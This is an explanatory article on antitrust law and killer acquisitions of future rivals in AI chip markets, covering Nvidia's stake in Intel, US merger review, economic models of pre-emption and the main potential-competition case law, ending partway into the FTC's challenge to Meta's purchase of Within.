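# Antitrust and the suppression of future rivals in chip markets

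## What is the concern, and who competes in AI chips?

Antitrust law, which most of the world calls competition law, limits what a company with market power may do to keep it. Most antitrust cases concern companies that already sell competing products. A smaller group, where the law is less settled, concerns companies that compete little or not at all with the dominant firm yet, but might become serious rivals if it left them alone. If the dominant firm buys all or part of such a company, any harm to customers comes years later and can't be observed directly, because it consists of lower prices or better products that they never get.

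Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, has bought a $5 billion stake in Intel. Intel makes the main processors in most personal computers and also designs graphics chips, the kind of chip that Nvidia's AI products developed from. Intel has only about 2% of the market for separate graphics cards, so judged by current sales, an alliance removes almost no competition in graphics. The concern is that Intel, which has the engineers, factories and customers to win a far larger share, has less reason to try once Nvidia is its shareholder and partner.

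Economists call the established seller in a market the incumbent. A potential competitor is a firm of any size outside that market that could plausibly enter it. A nascent competitor is a young firm whose innovation poses a serious but uncertain future threat to the incumbent. Groq, a start-up that designed its own AI chip and has licensed its technology to Nvidia, may be an example. In a killer acquisition, the incumbent buys a firm to stop the development of that firm's competing product.

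Authors define "potential competitor" and "nascent competitor" differently, and the definitions affect which firms count. The economist Jay Ezrielev, in *Shifting the Burden in Acquisitions of Nascent and Potential Competitors*, calls a firm a potential competitor if its current market share does not reflect its competitive significance. His definition covers nascent competitors and can include firms already selling in the market. The law professors Scott Hemphill and Tim Wu, whom Ezrielev quotes, use "nascent competitor" only for a company whose future innovation would be a "serious" threat to the incumbent. Ezrielev objects that a court cannot tell a "serious" threat from any other.

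Intel is hard to classify under these definitions. It is more than fifty years old, so it is not nascent in the sense of a young firm, but it fits Ezrielev's looser wording of a firm "not yet present in the market in a significant way". It has already entered the graphics card market, which strictly makes it a small actual competitor there, but it is much closer to a potential competitor in AI chips.

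The standard example of a killer acquisition is the drug company Questcor's 2013 purchase of the US rights to develop Synacthen, a possible rival to its own product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged the purchase. As Ezrielev recounts, Questcor's parent company settled by licensing the rights to another firm and paying $100 million. Most purchases of young companies are very different. Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012, when it had 30 million users, and by 2018 it had more than a billion. The product did very well, and people who object to the deal object to Instagram's loss of independence.

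### How the United States reviews a merger

The main US laws against suppressing future rivals are Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914) and Section 2 of the Sherman Act (1890). Section 7 bans acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Because of the word "may", a court can act on a prediction. Section 7 also covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock, so buying a minority stake can violate it, although shares held purely as an investment are exempt. Section 2 bans gaining or keeping a monopoly through exclusionary conduct, whether or not an acquisition is involved.

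The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division share enforcement of antitrust law. Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, companies have had to tell both agencies about large deals in advance.

1. Buyer and seller each file an HSR notification, with documents about the deal and the markets it touches. The duty applies above a value that the FTC adjusts every year ($126.4 million in 2025), subject to various exemptions. Filing starts a waiting period, 30 days for most deals, during which the parties may not close.
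2. The agencies settle which of them will investigate. Both receive the filing but only one takes the case, usually the one with more experience of the industry. The FTC has handled prominent chip mergers, including Nvidia's failed bid for the chip designer Arm, while the Justice Department has handled mergers between makers of chip-manufacturing equipment.
3. If the agency sees no problem, it can let the waiting period run out, or grant early termination, which ends the period ahead of time and lets the deal close at once.
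4. If it does see a possible problem, it issues a second request, a demand for far more documents and data. The parties then may not close until 30 days after they have substantially complied, and compliance commonly takes months.
5. At the end the agency drops the matter, negotiates a remedy (the sale of an overlapping business, for example) or sues. Neither agency can stop a deal from closing on its own authority. It needs an order from a federal judge, though the FTC can also try the merits before its own administrative judge.

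None of these steps makes a deal lawful. Under the HSR Act, an agency that doesn't act during the waiting period can still act later, and the government has no fixed deadline for challenging a merger. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court held that the stake violated Section 7. The FTC reviewed the Instagram purchase in 2012, let it close, and sued to undo it in 2020.

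The second suit also suggests how hard a late challenge can be to win. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the FTC, finding that it had not proved that Meta, Facebook's owner, still held a monopoly. A challenge brought years after a deal has to account for how the market has changed since, and for two businesses that have already merged their staff and systems.

The duty to notify is also separate from the ban itself, so a deal can violate Section 7 even if it is too small to report or its lawyers have structured it so that no filing is due.

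### What the chips do and who makes them

A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. It does a few tasks at a time, each very quickly. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers developed it to draw images, but it also suits neural networks, which consist largely of multiplications that can run in parallel. An AI accelerator is any chip built to speed up this arithmetic. Some accelerators are GPUs, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines. Others, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, lack graphics hardware and do little besides AI.

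In a data centre, CPUs and GPUs mostly work together rather than replace each other. Nvidia sells its flagship chips mostly in racks of 72 GPUs, with one Nvidia CPU for every two GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation counts chips. So a company like Intel can supply CPUs to go with Nvidia's GPUs while also being a possible rival to Nvidia in AI chips.

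Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers by running it over enormous amounts of data, and for the largest models it keeps many thousands of chips busy together for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. It splits more easily into small jobs, which gives a newcomer with one good specialised chip a place to start. Nvidia is also strong in inference, which brings in revenue from deployed models. In June, Chen (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training deeper into inference.

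Most of the companies in this market design chips but do not make them. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that runs chip factories for others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes how few companies the supply chain depends on after the design stage. One foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, produces nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories rely on. Google's TPU involves an additional company, Broadcom. Google designs the architecture and buys the chips from Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders them from TSMC.

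This arrangement spares a start-up from building a factory, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, but the start-up must compete for TSMC's capacity and scarce memory with Nvidia, a far larger customer. Epoch AI judges that memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. Intel is unusual among American designers because it owns advanced factories, so it could in principle challenge both Nvidia in design and TSMC in manufacturing.

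Two further products tie customers to Nvidia. The first is its interconnect, the links and switches that let many chips work as one machine. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, about $20 billion of the $131.4 billion that Nvidia's data-centre division took in between February and October 2025 came from networking, and the rest came from computing. The second is CUDA, the software platform that programmers have used since 2007 to write code for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia builds CUDA for its own hardware, so customers who switch to another chip must adapt and retest their code, which may then run more slowly.

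The tie doesn't affect everyone equally. Google can afford to write software for its own chips, and so can an AI lab that spends billions on computing, but a university or a mid-sized company probably can't. A dominant firm can also keep rivals out without buying them, by denying them access to this kind of product or offering it on worse terms, which antitrust lawyers call foreclosure.

### How large is Nvidia's lead?

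The most careful public estimates of AI chip sales come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database built from company revenue, reported prices and disclosures. By the fourth quarter of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips but over 66% of the computing capacity, because its chips are more powerful on average. Google came second by number of chips, and Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei had smaller shares. The database does not include Intel.

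These figures are estimates, and most of the ranges span a factor of about two. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable and those for Amazon the least. They also cover all chips shipped over several years, so they lag behind current sales, which are changing. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) estimated Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%, but cited a forecast that shipments of custom chips, which cloud companies design for themselves, would grow by 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market.

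Figures for the third quarter of 2026 show the same trend. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that TPU shipments rose by about 65% in three months, to roughly 800,000 chips, and that their combined computing power doubled. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports that data-centre GPU shipments rose by 29% over the same quarter, to 3.75 million. Different organisations made the two estimates with different methods, so a precise ratio would mean little, but shipments of Google's chips are clearly growing faster, from a smaller base.

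PC graphics is a separate business in which the companies rank differently. Manufacturers shipped 11.2 million graphics cards in the third quarter of 2026, according to Peddie's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026). Nvidia had about 89% of them, AMD about 9% and Intel about 2%, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*.

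If the market also includes the graphics circuits built into a PC's main processor, the total rises to 72.8 million units and the ranking changes, with Intel first. Peddie reports that Intel's shipments grew by 0.8% while the total fell by 3.6%, and that Intel's share rose by 2.6 percentage points. If s is Intel's earlier share in percent, then s × 1.008/0.964 = s + 2.6, which gives about 57% before and about 60% after. The same calculation gives Nvidia about 22% and AMD about 18%. The three shares add up to almost exactly 100%, which gives the method some support, and Intel's share is close to the 61% that Wccftech's *PC GPU Shipments Increased 2.5% In Q3 2025* reports for a year earlier.

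Intel has 2% or 60% of the market, depending on how one defines it. To test a proposed market definition, antitrust agencies ask whether a single firm that controlled every product in that market could profitably raise prices by a small but lasting amount, typically 5%. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to products outside the proposed market, the definition is too narrow. Few people who want a card for demanding games would settle for built-in graphics if cards became 5% more expensive. Separate cards are therefore the more sensible market for judging Nvidia, and the 60% figure mostly reflects how many PC processors Intel sells.

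With AI chips the hard question is whether to count the ones that cloud companies design for their own use. A regulator could leave them out on the ground that a customer cannot buy them. Nvidia's share would then look overwhelming. Tom's Hardware gives custom chips a projected 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026; set beside Nvidia's 70% of chips, that leaves very little for AMD and everyone else who sells on the open market. (One figure counts servers and the other chips, so this is only a rough guide.)

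The case for leaving them out of the market has weakened, though. Epoch AI found that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs, and each of those chips met a need that Nvidia might otherwise have filled. Google's chips are now reaching outside customers too. In October the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, that Oracle would offer them through its cloud, and that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments were tied to them. If Nvidia raised its prices, a large AI lab could move at least part of its work to TPUs. For a smaller buyer whose code depends on CUDA, the narrower market may still be the right one.

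A chip's competitors also differ from country to country, because US export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC and restricted what Nvidia may sell in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, but Huawei is not a realistic alternative for a data-centre operator in Texas.

Under any definition of the market, shares of current sales leave out most of the firms that might matter later. Peddie's company tracks 151 companies with more than 290 AI processor products. A handful of designers account for the large majority of computing capacity, so most of the 151 must have a share close to zero. Nvidia could buy almost any one of them without visibly changing its own share.

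## Why would a dominant firm pay to remove a rival that has not yet arrived?

The economics of buying out a future rival comes mainly from two articles. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 why a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does, but Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 why the monopolist may still outspend the newcomer to get it. Together, these results explain how a dominant firm can badly want to own a new product and still have little reason to sell it.

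### Replacement and pre-emption

Arrow looked at how much profit an invention adds for the firm that owns it. Suppose a new production method would bring its owner a profit of 120. A firm in a highly competitive industry makes almost nothing from the old method, so it gains nearly the whole 120. A monopolist that already makes 100 gains only 20, because most of the new profit replaces profit it already had. Economists call this the replacement effect.

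Arrow's result needs strong assumptions, which Gilbert (2006) sets out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation. The monopolist must be safe from entry, the inventor must be fully protected from imitators, and the invention must be a cheaper way to make an existing product. New products are harder to analyse, and an AI chip is usually a new product. A monopolist can sell the old and new versions to different customers and earn more than it would from either alone. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, a theoretical paper, this can reverse Arrow's ranking. In one of its models, where customers differ in taste, a monopolist gains more from a new product than a newcomer would, if and only if the new product is better than the old one.

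Gilbert and Newbery dropped the assumption that the monopolist is safe from entry. If a newcomer could get the invention instead, the monopolist also has to count the profit it would lose to competition. Their argument depends on a monopolist's profit being larger than the combined profits of the two firms that would share the market after entry. Salop (2021) writes in *Potential Competition and Antitrust Analysis* that this is normally true because the two firms would compete on price.

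Suppose a monopolist earns 100, and a start-up has a 20% chance of entering its market. If the start-up enters, prices fall and each firm earns 35. The incumbent therefore expects to lose 0.2 × (100 − 35) = 13 if it leaves the start-up alone, and would pay up to 13 to prevent entry. The start-up expects to earn 0.2 × 35 = 7 before costs, so both companies do better with a sale at any price between 7 and 13. The difference of 6 arises because entry would cut the industry's total profit by 30, from 100 to 70, and has a 20% chance of happening. Customers would have gained that 30 through lower prices, but they have no part in the negotiation.

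The incumbent can also outbid other buyers, because a company with no product in this market would value the start-up at the same 7 as its founders do. Salop points out that the same arithmetic applies to anything else a newcomer needs. An incumbent could spend up to 13 to tie up a scarce component, such as high-bandwidth memory, and the start-up could not afford to match it.

Gilbert and Newbery had a patent race in mind. In their model, a monopolist outspends an entrant on research to get the patent first, even if it is worse at research. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this only works if firms cannot sell their patents afterwards. If they can, the better researcher wins the race, one firm buys the other's patent, and the monopoly survives without the wasted research. (In Salant's analysis the entrant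 is as likely to be the buyer as the incumbent, which seems unlikely when the entrant is a start-up and the incumbent is Nvidia.) A year later Jennifer Reinganum showed that pre-emption can also fail when the outcome of research is uncertain. Salant's objection weakens the case for a patent race, but a dominant firm still has the same motive to buy a future rival.

### Buying a product in order to shelve it

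So far we have assumed that the start-up's product costs nothing to finish. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) model a project that is expensive to develop, so its owner must decide whether to continue. The owner continues if ρΔ − k ≥ L, where ρ is the probability of success, Δ is the profit that success would add, k is the remaining development cost and L is what the project would fetch if abandoned.

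In the example, the remaining cost is 4, the abandoned project is worth nothing, and a monopolist that owns both products earns 110. Success adds 35 for the start-up, so continuing is worth 0.2 × 35 = 7, more than the cost of 4. Success adds only 10 for the incumbent, so continuing is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, less than the cost. The start-up would finish the product and the incumbent would shelve it.

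| Expected profit, before any purchase price | Incumbent | Start-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up stays independent | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Incumbent buys it and shelves the product | 100 | – | 100 |
| Incumbent buys it and finishes the product | 98 | – | 98 |

The start-up will now accept anything above 3, and the incumbent will still pay up to 13. The incumbent would finish the product after buying it if the remaining cost were below 2, and nobody would finish it if that cost were above 7. Killer acquisitions happen when the cost is between 2 and 7, where the product is worth finishing only for a company with no existing sales to protect.

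An incumbent that is better at development may continue a project that this one would stop. At a cost of 4, it would need a success rate above 40%, twice the start-up's. Nvidia's experience and access to factories could plausibly give it that kind of advantage over a small company.

Customers can lose even if the incumbent finishes the product it bought. One company then sets the prices of both products and has no reason to make one cheaper to take sales from the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such a purchase "acquiring to continue," and in their model the buyer profits from the weaker competition. So a product's survival or success doesn't show that the purchase was harmless. The complaint about Instagram rests on the same point.

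### Where the reasoning breaks down

The example assumes a single start-up whose product is a close substitute for the incumbent's but not much better. Different assumptions can change the answer completely.

Salop notes that monopoly profit is not always higher than the combined profits of two competitors, since an entrant may have much lower costs or a much better product. Suppose the start-up's chip is so good that it would earn 110 after entry and leave the incumbent with 20. The start-up's prospects are then worth 0.2 × 110 − 4 = 18, while the incumbent expects to lose only 0.2 × 80 = 16. The incumbent would therefore not pay enough to persuade the start-up to shelve the chip, though it might still buy the company to sell the chip itself.

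An incumbent also has less reason to buy a possible entrant when there are many others. If ten such start-ups exist, each with an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Buying one of them lowers that only to 87%, which is worth about 1.7 to the incumbent (assuming, for simplicity, that a second entrant would do it no further harm). Buying all ten could still be profitable if no more appeared. Of the 151 companies with AI processors, probably only a few could get the foundry capacity, memory and software to challenge Nvidia seriously, so it faces fewer potential rivals than that number suggests.

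If an incumbent already shares its market with several established rivals, a new product takes sales from all of them, so the incumbent has less of its own profit to protect. Cunningham and colleagues show that its decisions then move closer to those of an independent start-up. Each incumbent would also prefer that another one paid to remove the newcomer. These effects only partly weaken Nvidia's incentive, because AMD and Google would share some of the damage from a successful new chip, but Nvidia has by far the most to lose.

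Purchases can also bring start-ups into existence. Suppose founding the company costs 5. Nobody would spend 5 for prospects worth 3, but founders who expect to sell to the incumbent for 8, halfway between 3 and 13, would start the company. Defenders of acquisitions often make this argument, and it has merit, but customers benefit only if the hope of a sale also draws in companies whose products reach the market. In the example, customers gain nothing from the extra start-up because the incumbent shelves the product. The founders must also get a good price, since the prospect of a sale at 3 adds no incentive. Cunningham and colleagues warn that founders who hope for a buyout may prefer near-copies of an incumbent's product to something truly new, because the incumbent will pay to remove near-copies.

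Some start-ups make products that increase demand for the incumbent's own, such as better networking for GPUs. If owning both would raise the incumbent's profit from 100 to 150, finishing the project is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, well above the cost of 4, and the start-up would not have taken the incumbent's customers. Salop cautions that a company with a complementary product may grow into a direct competitor or help the incumbent's existing rivals. A networking start-up that sells to both AMD and Nvidia makes AMD's chips more useful, and Nvidia could end that by buying it.

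Last, the start-up may have run out of money. If it can't raise the 4 it needs, it has no chance of entering, and buying it removes no competition. In practice this defence depends on who else was interested. An investor, or a buyer from outside the market, ought to be interested if they know that an outlay of 4 buys prospects worth 7, but investors don't know these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that every company knows the probabilities and profits, whereas even experts can disagree about whether a new chip design will work.

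### What happened to 16,000 drug projects

Cunningham and colleagues tested their model on the drug industry, where products pass through standard stages that outsiders can follow even after a project changes owner. They tracked 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. For 22% of the projects, another firm later bought the company that started them. The researchers counted a purchased project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism. Two blood-pressure drugs would overlap only if they worked the same way, such as by blocking calcium channels. By this narrow test, nearly a quarter of the purchased projects overlapped.

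Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a drug, so the researchers recorded whether each project showed any sign of development in a given year, such as a new trial or patent application. About 20% of projects did in an average year. After a purchase, the adjusted rate was 17.5% for projects that did not overlap with the buyer's and 13.4% for those that did, which is 23.4% lower in relative terms. Before the purchases, the two groups had similar rates of development.

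Most of the difference came from projects that stopped at once and never resumed. As the model predicts, the difference was concentrated in markets with few existing drugs, where overlapping projects were about 36% less likely to show development than other purchased projects. In more crowded markets, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. In a further test, the drop was larger where the buyer's own patent had more than five years left, but the test used few drugs and the result depended on the choice of statistical controls.

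Deal sizes also provide some evidence of intent. Overlapping deals, unlike other deals, clustered just below the value at which most drug companies had to file an HSR notification. Among all purchases just below that value, 1.8% led to a drug launch, compared with 9.1% of those just above it. The researchers found no such jump around an arbitrary value chosen for comparison.

A buyer might drop an overlapping drug for harmless reasons, and Cunningham and colleagues checked several:

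- The buyer may have kept the best of several projects. But the result also holds for companies with only one drug, where the buyer had nothing to choose between.
- The buyer may have wanted the underlying technology. But its later drugs were no closer in chemical structure to the purchased one than its earlier drugs had been.
- It may have wanted the scientists. But only 22% of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did produced fewer patents than before.
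- The drug may already have been failing. But development had not slowed before the purchase, and buyers of overlapping projects did not pay less.

From these rates they estimated how common killer acquisitions are. If a fraction ν of overlapping purchases had no chance of development, and the rest were developed as often as other purchased projects, then 13.4% = (1 − ν) × 17.5%, and ν is about 23.4%. Since 22.7% of purchased projects overlapped, killer acquisitions make up about 5.3% of all purchases, or 46 a year. Using projects that nobody bought as the comparison gives 7.4%, or 63 a year. These estimates are inferred from averages and don't identify any particular deal as a killer acquisition. Companies also chose which projects to buy, so an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain part of the gap. The checks make that less likely but can't exclude it.

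Even on the higher estimate, more than nine in ten purchases were not of this kind. In *Technology Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, Manne, Bowman and Auer (2022) argue that the evidence is weaker than its supporters suggest, and that nobody has shown that allowing such deals does more harm than blocking good ones by mistake. All three work at the International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally sceptical of tougher merger rules. They also dispute a well-known suspected case, in which the medical-device maker Covidien ended a ventilator project called Aura. In their view, the ventilator market was highly competitive and ending the project may have been efficient. The two sides are closer on the wider question than they look, because Cunningham and colleagues themselves call the overall effect on society ambiguous. They estimate that about 13 more drug projects a year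 would have stayed in development if overlapping projects had continued at the same rate as those nobody bought.

Chips resemble drugs in ways that are relevant to the model. The two industries spend a larger share of revenue on research than any others in US manufacturing. A promising chip design, like a promising molecule, needs much more investment before it earns anything, and in both industries a few incumbents have very large profits to protect.

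Chips differ from drugs in serious ways, though. A drug patent covers a particular molecule, so whoever buys the patent can stop the product. Much of a chip start-up's value lies in its engineers and software, and the engineers can leave to start another company. Chip technology is also easier to reuse. If Nvidia bought a start-up and dropped its chip, the best ideas might reappear in Nvidia's next GPU, and anyone counting discontinued products would mistake the deal for a killer acquisition. A working chip is not yet a competitor in the way an approved drug is, because customers still have to move their code to it. Chip companies also have no equivalent of clinical trials to make their progress visible, so the study would be hard to repeat for semiconductors.

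The drug study is good evidence that the motive exists and that some companies act on it, especially where competition is already weak. Its estimate of 5% to 7% should not be applied to chips, where the figure could be much lower or higher.

### Funding for start-ups near a dominant firm

A dominant firm's purchase of one start-up may also affect others. Investors talk of a "kill zone" around a dominant firm, where start-ups struggle to raise money. Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales modelled this idea formally in 2020 and presented evidence that, after large acquisitions by Google and Facebook, venture funding fell for start-ups similar to those acquired.

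They argue that customers who expect a dominant platform to buy an entrant and add the entrant's features to its own product have little reason to go through the trouble of switching. The entrant then wins fewer customers and is acquired for less, and investors become less willing to fund the next one. Similarly, an AI laboratory that expects Nvidia to absorb a start-up's chip design and support it in CUDA may wait instead of rewriting its code.

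Manne and colleagues doubt both the theory and the evidence. They argue that making mergers harder reduces investment in young companies, which makes sense if investors count on a sale to get their money back. The economist Luís Cabral has also warned that tighter merger rules for technology companies could discourage innovation.

Funding data alone can't easily decide between these views. A drop in funding after a big purchase might mean that investors fear the buyer, or that the best company in the field has gone and the others were never worth backing. In the worked example, the effect depends on the price. If start-ups typically sell for close to 3, investors gain nothing from an incumbent that buys start-ups, and customers who hold back leave them worse off. If the price is close to 13, investors benefit greatly from having such a buyer. Evidence from social media and search may not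 show which case better describes chips, where a start-up needs far more capital and a single large customer can keep it alive.

### Intel with and without AMD

The most detailed evidence on chips concerns a rival that had already arrived. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) models the market for PC processors, in which Intel and AMD together made 95% of sales. In the model, each company sets its price and research spending every quarter, and customers decide whether to buy now or wait for something better. Research is more likely to succeed if the company spends more or is catching up with a leader. Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to data on prices, performance and market shares from 1993 to 2004, then ran it again as if AMD had never existed, which is different from simulating a merger.

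Without AMD, Intel innovated 4.2% faster. Research spending was about $1.67 billion a quarter, roughly twice the two companies' combined spending in the original version. Processors don't wear out, and 82% of PC purchases in 2004 were replacements, so even without rivals, Intel would have to compete with the chips it had already sold. It would need to offer something better to persuade people to upgrade, and as a monopolist it could charge more for the improvement.

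Customers were still about $12 billion a year worse off, because prices were 50% higher and this outweighed the benefit of faster progress. Intel's extra profit was larger than that loss, so the combined surplus of companies and customers rose by about 1%.

Goettler and Gordon also simulated an Intel that kept AMD out of part of the market, as AMD had accused it of doing. Customers were slightly better off with some of the market closed to AMD, because faster innovation more than made up for higher prices. They gained most when 40% of the market was closed, but were worse off with all of it closed than with none.

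These findings depend heavily on replacement sales. If enough new customers enter the market, a monopolist has less need to make its old chips obsolete, and the version with two competitors produces more innovation than the monopoly version. The result also reverses if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, or if each company can copy the other to a moderate extent.

AI chips in 2026 look more like the reversed case. Shipments of data-centre GPUs are growing too fast for replacements to explain, so many of the buyers must be adding capacity. AI developers also tend to value performance highly, although with orders this large they can hardly ignore price. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that Nvidia would innovate faster without rivals. In the model, profit margins also rose steadily as AMD lost access to more of the market. This result on prices is easier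 to apply to AI chips because it doesn't depend on replacement sales in the same way.

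## What must be proved in the United States to stop the purchase of a future rival?

An economist can object to a purchase because it removes a chance of competition, even a small one. In the earlier example, the start-up had a 20% chance of entering and saving customers 30, so its sale cost them an expected 6. A US court would probably have allowed that sale, because judges generally ask whether the start-up would probably have entered, and a 20% chance is too low to meet that test.

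Courts require a "reasonable probability" of harm, though the wording of Section 7 doesn't settle how likely the harm must be. *The Limitations and Implications of a Nascent Company Acquisition* (Bernstein, 2023) traces that phrase to the 1957 du Pont decision.

### The two theories

When the merging companies do not yet compete, the government can rely on either of two theories. In actual potential competition, one company would probably have entered the other's market without the deal, so customers lose that future competition. In perceived potential competition, companies already in the market hold prices down or improve their products faster because they think an outsider might enter. Once the deal removes that threat, they can raise prices or improve their products more slowly, so customers lose a benefit they already have.

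Suppose Nvidia charges less for its GPUs than it could because it fears that higher margins would draw Intel into the market. Customers benefit even if Intel has given up on entering, as long as Nvidia doesn't know that. A merger of the two would end the benefit. If Nvidia sets its prices without considering Intel, the perceived potential competition theory fails, and the government has to prove that Intel would have entered.

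Both theories apply only in a concentrated market with few other likely entrants. A tenth competitor changes little in a market that already has nine, and losing one possible entrant matters little if many others are equally ready to enter. For the actual theory, the government must also show that the outsider could feasibly have entered the market, would probably have done so fairly soon, and would have noticeably improved competition by entering. For the perceived theory, it must show that incumbents saw the outsider as a likely entrant and behaved differently as a result.

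The future entrant can be the buyer or the target, and the evidence in dispute depends on which it is. If a large company buys its way into a new market, the lost competitor is the product it would otherwise have built. Such a company usually has the money to enter, so the parties argue about whether it had the skills and the desire. If a dominant firm buys a start-up that threatens it, nobody doubts that the start-up wanted to enter, so the parties argue about whether it could. In AI chips the usual worry is a dominant firm buying a smaller one, but both companies in a deal can be future entrants. A deal between Nvidia and Intel could raise both issues, because Intel might challenge Nvidia in AI chips and Nvidia, which already makes CPUs for data centres, might challenge Intel in PC processors.

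### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court developed these theories in a few cases between 1964 and 1974, about chemicals, bleach, beer and banks.

In *Penn-Olin* (1964), two chemical companies had set up a joint venture to make sodium chlorate in the south-eastern United States. The trial judge dismissed the government's case because it was unlikely that both companies would have built their own plants there. The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test, because competition could also suffer if one company would have built a plant while the other remained a threat to enter the market. The judge then found that probably neither would have built one, and the Supreme Court, split equally, left that finding in place.

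In *Procter & Gamble* (1967), the Court upheld the FTC's order to undo Procter's purchase of Clorox, which made almost half of the liquid bleach sold in the country. Procter, a household-goods company, sold no bleach, but the Court considered it the company most likely to enter the market. The Court also expected smaller bleach makers to compete less boldly against a company with Procter's advertising budget. This second argument, that the purchase would make a dominant product harder to challenge, doesn't depend on Procter having been a future rival.

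*Falstaff* (1973) separated the two theories most clearly. The brewer Falstaff had bought the largest seller of beer in New England, and its managers testified that they would never have entered the region except by buying a brewery. The trial judge believed them and dismissed the case. The Supreme Court sent it back because the managers' private intentions did not settle whether brewers in New England had set their prices with Falstaff's possible entry in mind. The Court left open whether the loss of future entry is enough on its own to violate Section 7.

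A year later, in *Marine Bancorporation*, a large Seattle bank wanted to buy a bank in Spokane, where it had long hoped to do business. The government lost, largely because any independent entry would have been too small to matter. *Acquisitions of "Nascent" Competitors* (Jacobson and Mufarrige, 2020) lists five things the government would have had to prove: a substantially concentrated market, a feasible means of entry, probable entry, few other potential entrants, and a significant benefit to competition. A feasible means could include a "toe-hold" purchase, in which the outsider buys a much smaller company and expands it.

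The Court again declined to decide whether the actual theory is valid. *Marine Bancorporation* was still its latest decision on such mergers 46 years later, when Jacobson and Mufarrige wrote. Lower courts have therefore spent decades applying the requirements of a theory that the Supreme Court has never adopted.

### How likely, and how soon?

The Supreme Court also left the standard of proof to the lower courts, which chose different ones. According to Bernstein, the Second Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers New York) asks whether the company "would likely" have entered, while the Fifth and Eighth Circuits ask for a reasonable probability. The Fourth Circuit wanted "clear proof" in a 1977 case. All of these standards require that entry be more likely than not, which probably matters more than their differences in wording.

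This threshold suits the purchase of one strong candidate but works badly for a series of purchases. A dominant firm could buy the ten start-ups in the earlier example one at a time and each time truthfully tell the judge that the start-up would probably have failed, even though at least one of the ten would very probably have succeeded.

Courts also require entry in the "near future" but don't say how many years that covers. Bernstein considers this too narrow for start-ups. When entry is further off, he would have judges ask whether the start-up's own competitors have raised venture funding and have a working business plan, and whether the dominant firm has the resources and incentive to enter on its own. These facts are easier to establish than a launch date years away. But they would be true of almost any well-funded field, including AI chips, so they do little to distinguish harmful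 purchases from harmless ones.

Ezrielev raises the opposite worry about a proposal to block purchases of firms "reasonably likely" to become rivals. He asks whether this wording would cover a 25% chance of entry within ten years, or a 20% chance within five. It's a fair question, though the courts' "near future" standard is hardly more precise.

The government has rarely won on the theory of actual potential competition. A Westlaw Today article by lawyers who defended Meta counts one victory since 1973. Jacobson and Mufarrige, whose firm represents Google and other platform companies, describe a case that fits that description. The FTC ordered an end to a joint venture in outboard motors between the American company Brunswick and Yamaha of Japan, and an appeals court agreed in 1981. Yamaha later entered the US market anyway and became a significant competitor. This is unusually good evidence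 that a prediction of entry was right, because in most cases nobody learns whether the company would have entered.

The FTC was less successful against Steris, a dominant US supplier of sterilisation services that wanted to buy a leading foreign one. In 2015 a judge let the deal go ahead because the evidence did not show that the foreign company, despite its plans to enter the United States, would have done so without the deal.

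Counting court victories understates the influence of these theories, because many companies settle. Jacobson and Mufarrige give the example of the drug makers Upjohn and Pharmacia, two of very few companies in the late stages of developing a certain type of colorectal cancer treatment. The FTC obtained a settlement in 1996, before the market existed. It reached several similar settlements over drugs, whose approval process makes it easier to predict who will enter the market and when.

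### Meta's purchase of Within

The fullest modern test of the actual potential competition theory was the FTC's challenge to Meta's agreement to buy Within, the maker of the virtual-reality exercise app Supernatural. (This was separate from the monopoly case over Instagram and WhatsApp.) Meta sold the most popular headset and owned several games for it, but it had no dedicated fitness app. The FTC argued that the buyer, Meta, was the future entrant because it would have built such an app if it could not buy Within.

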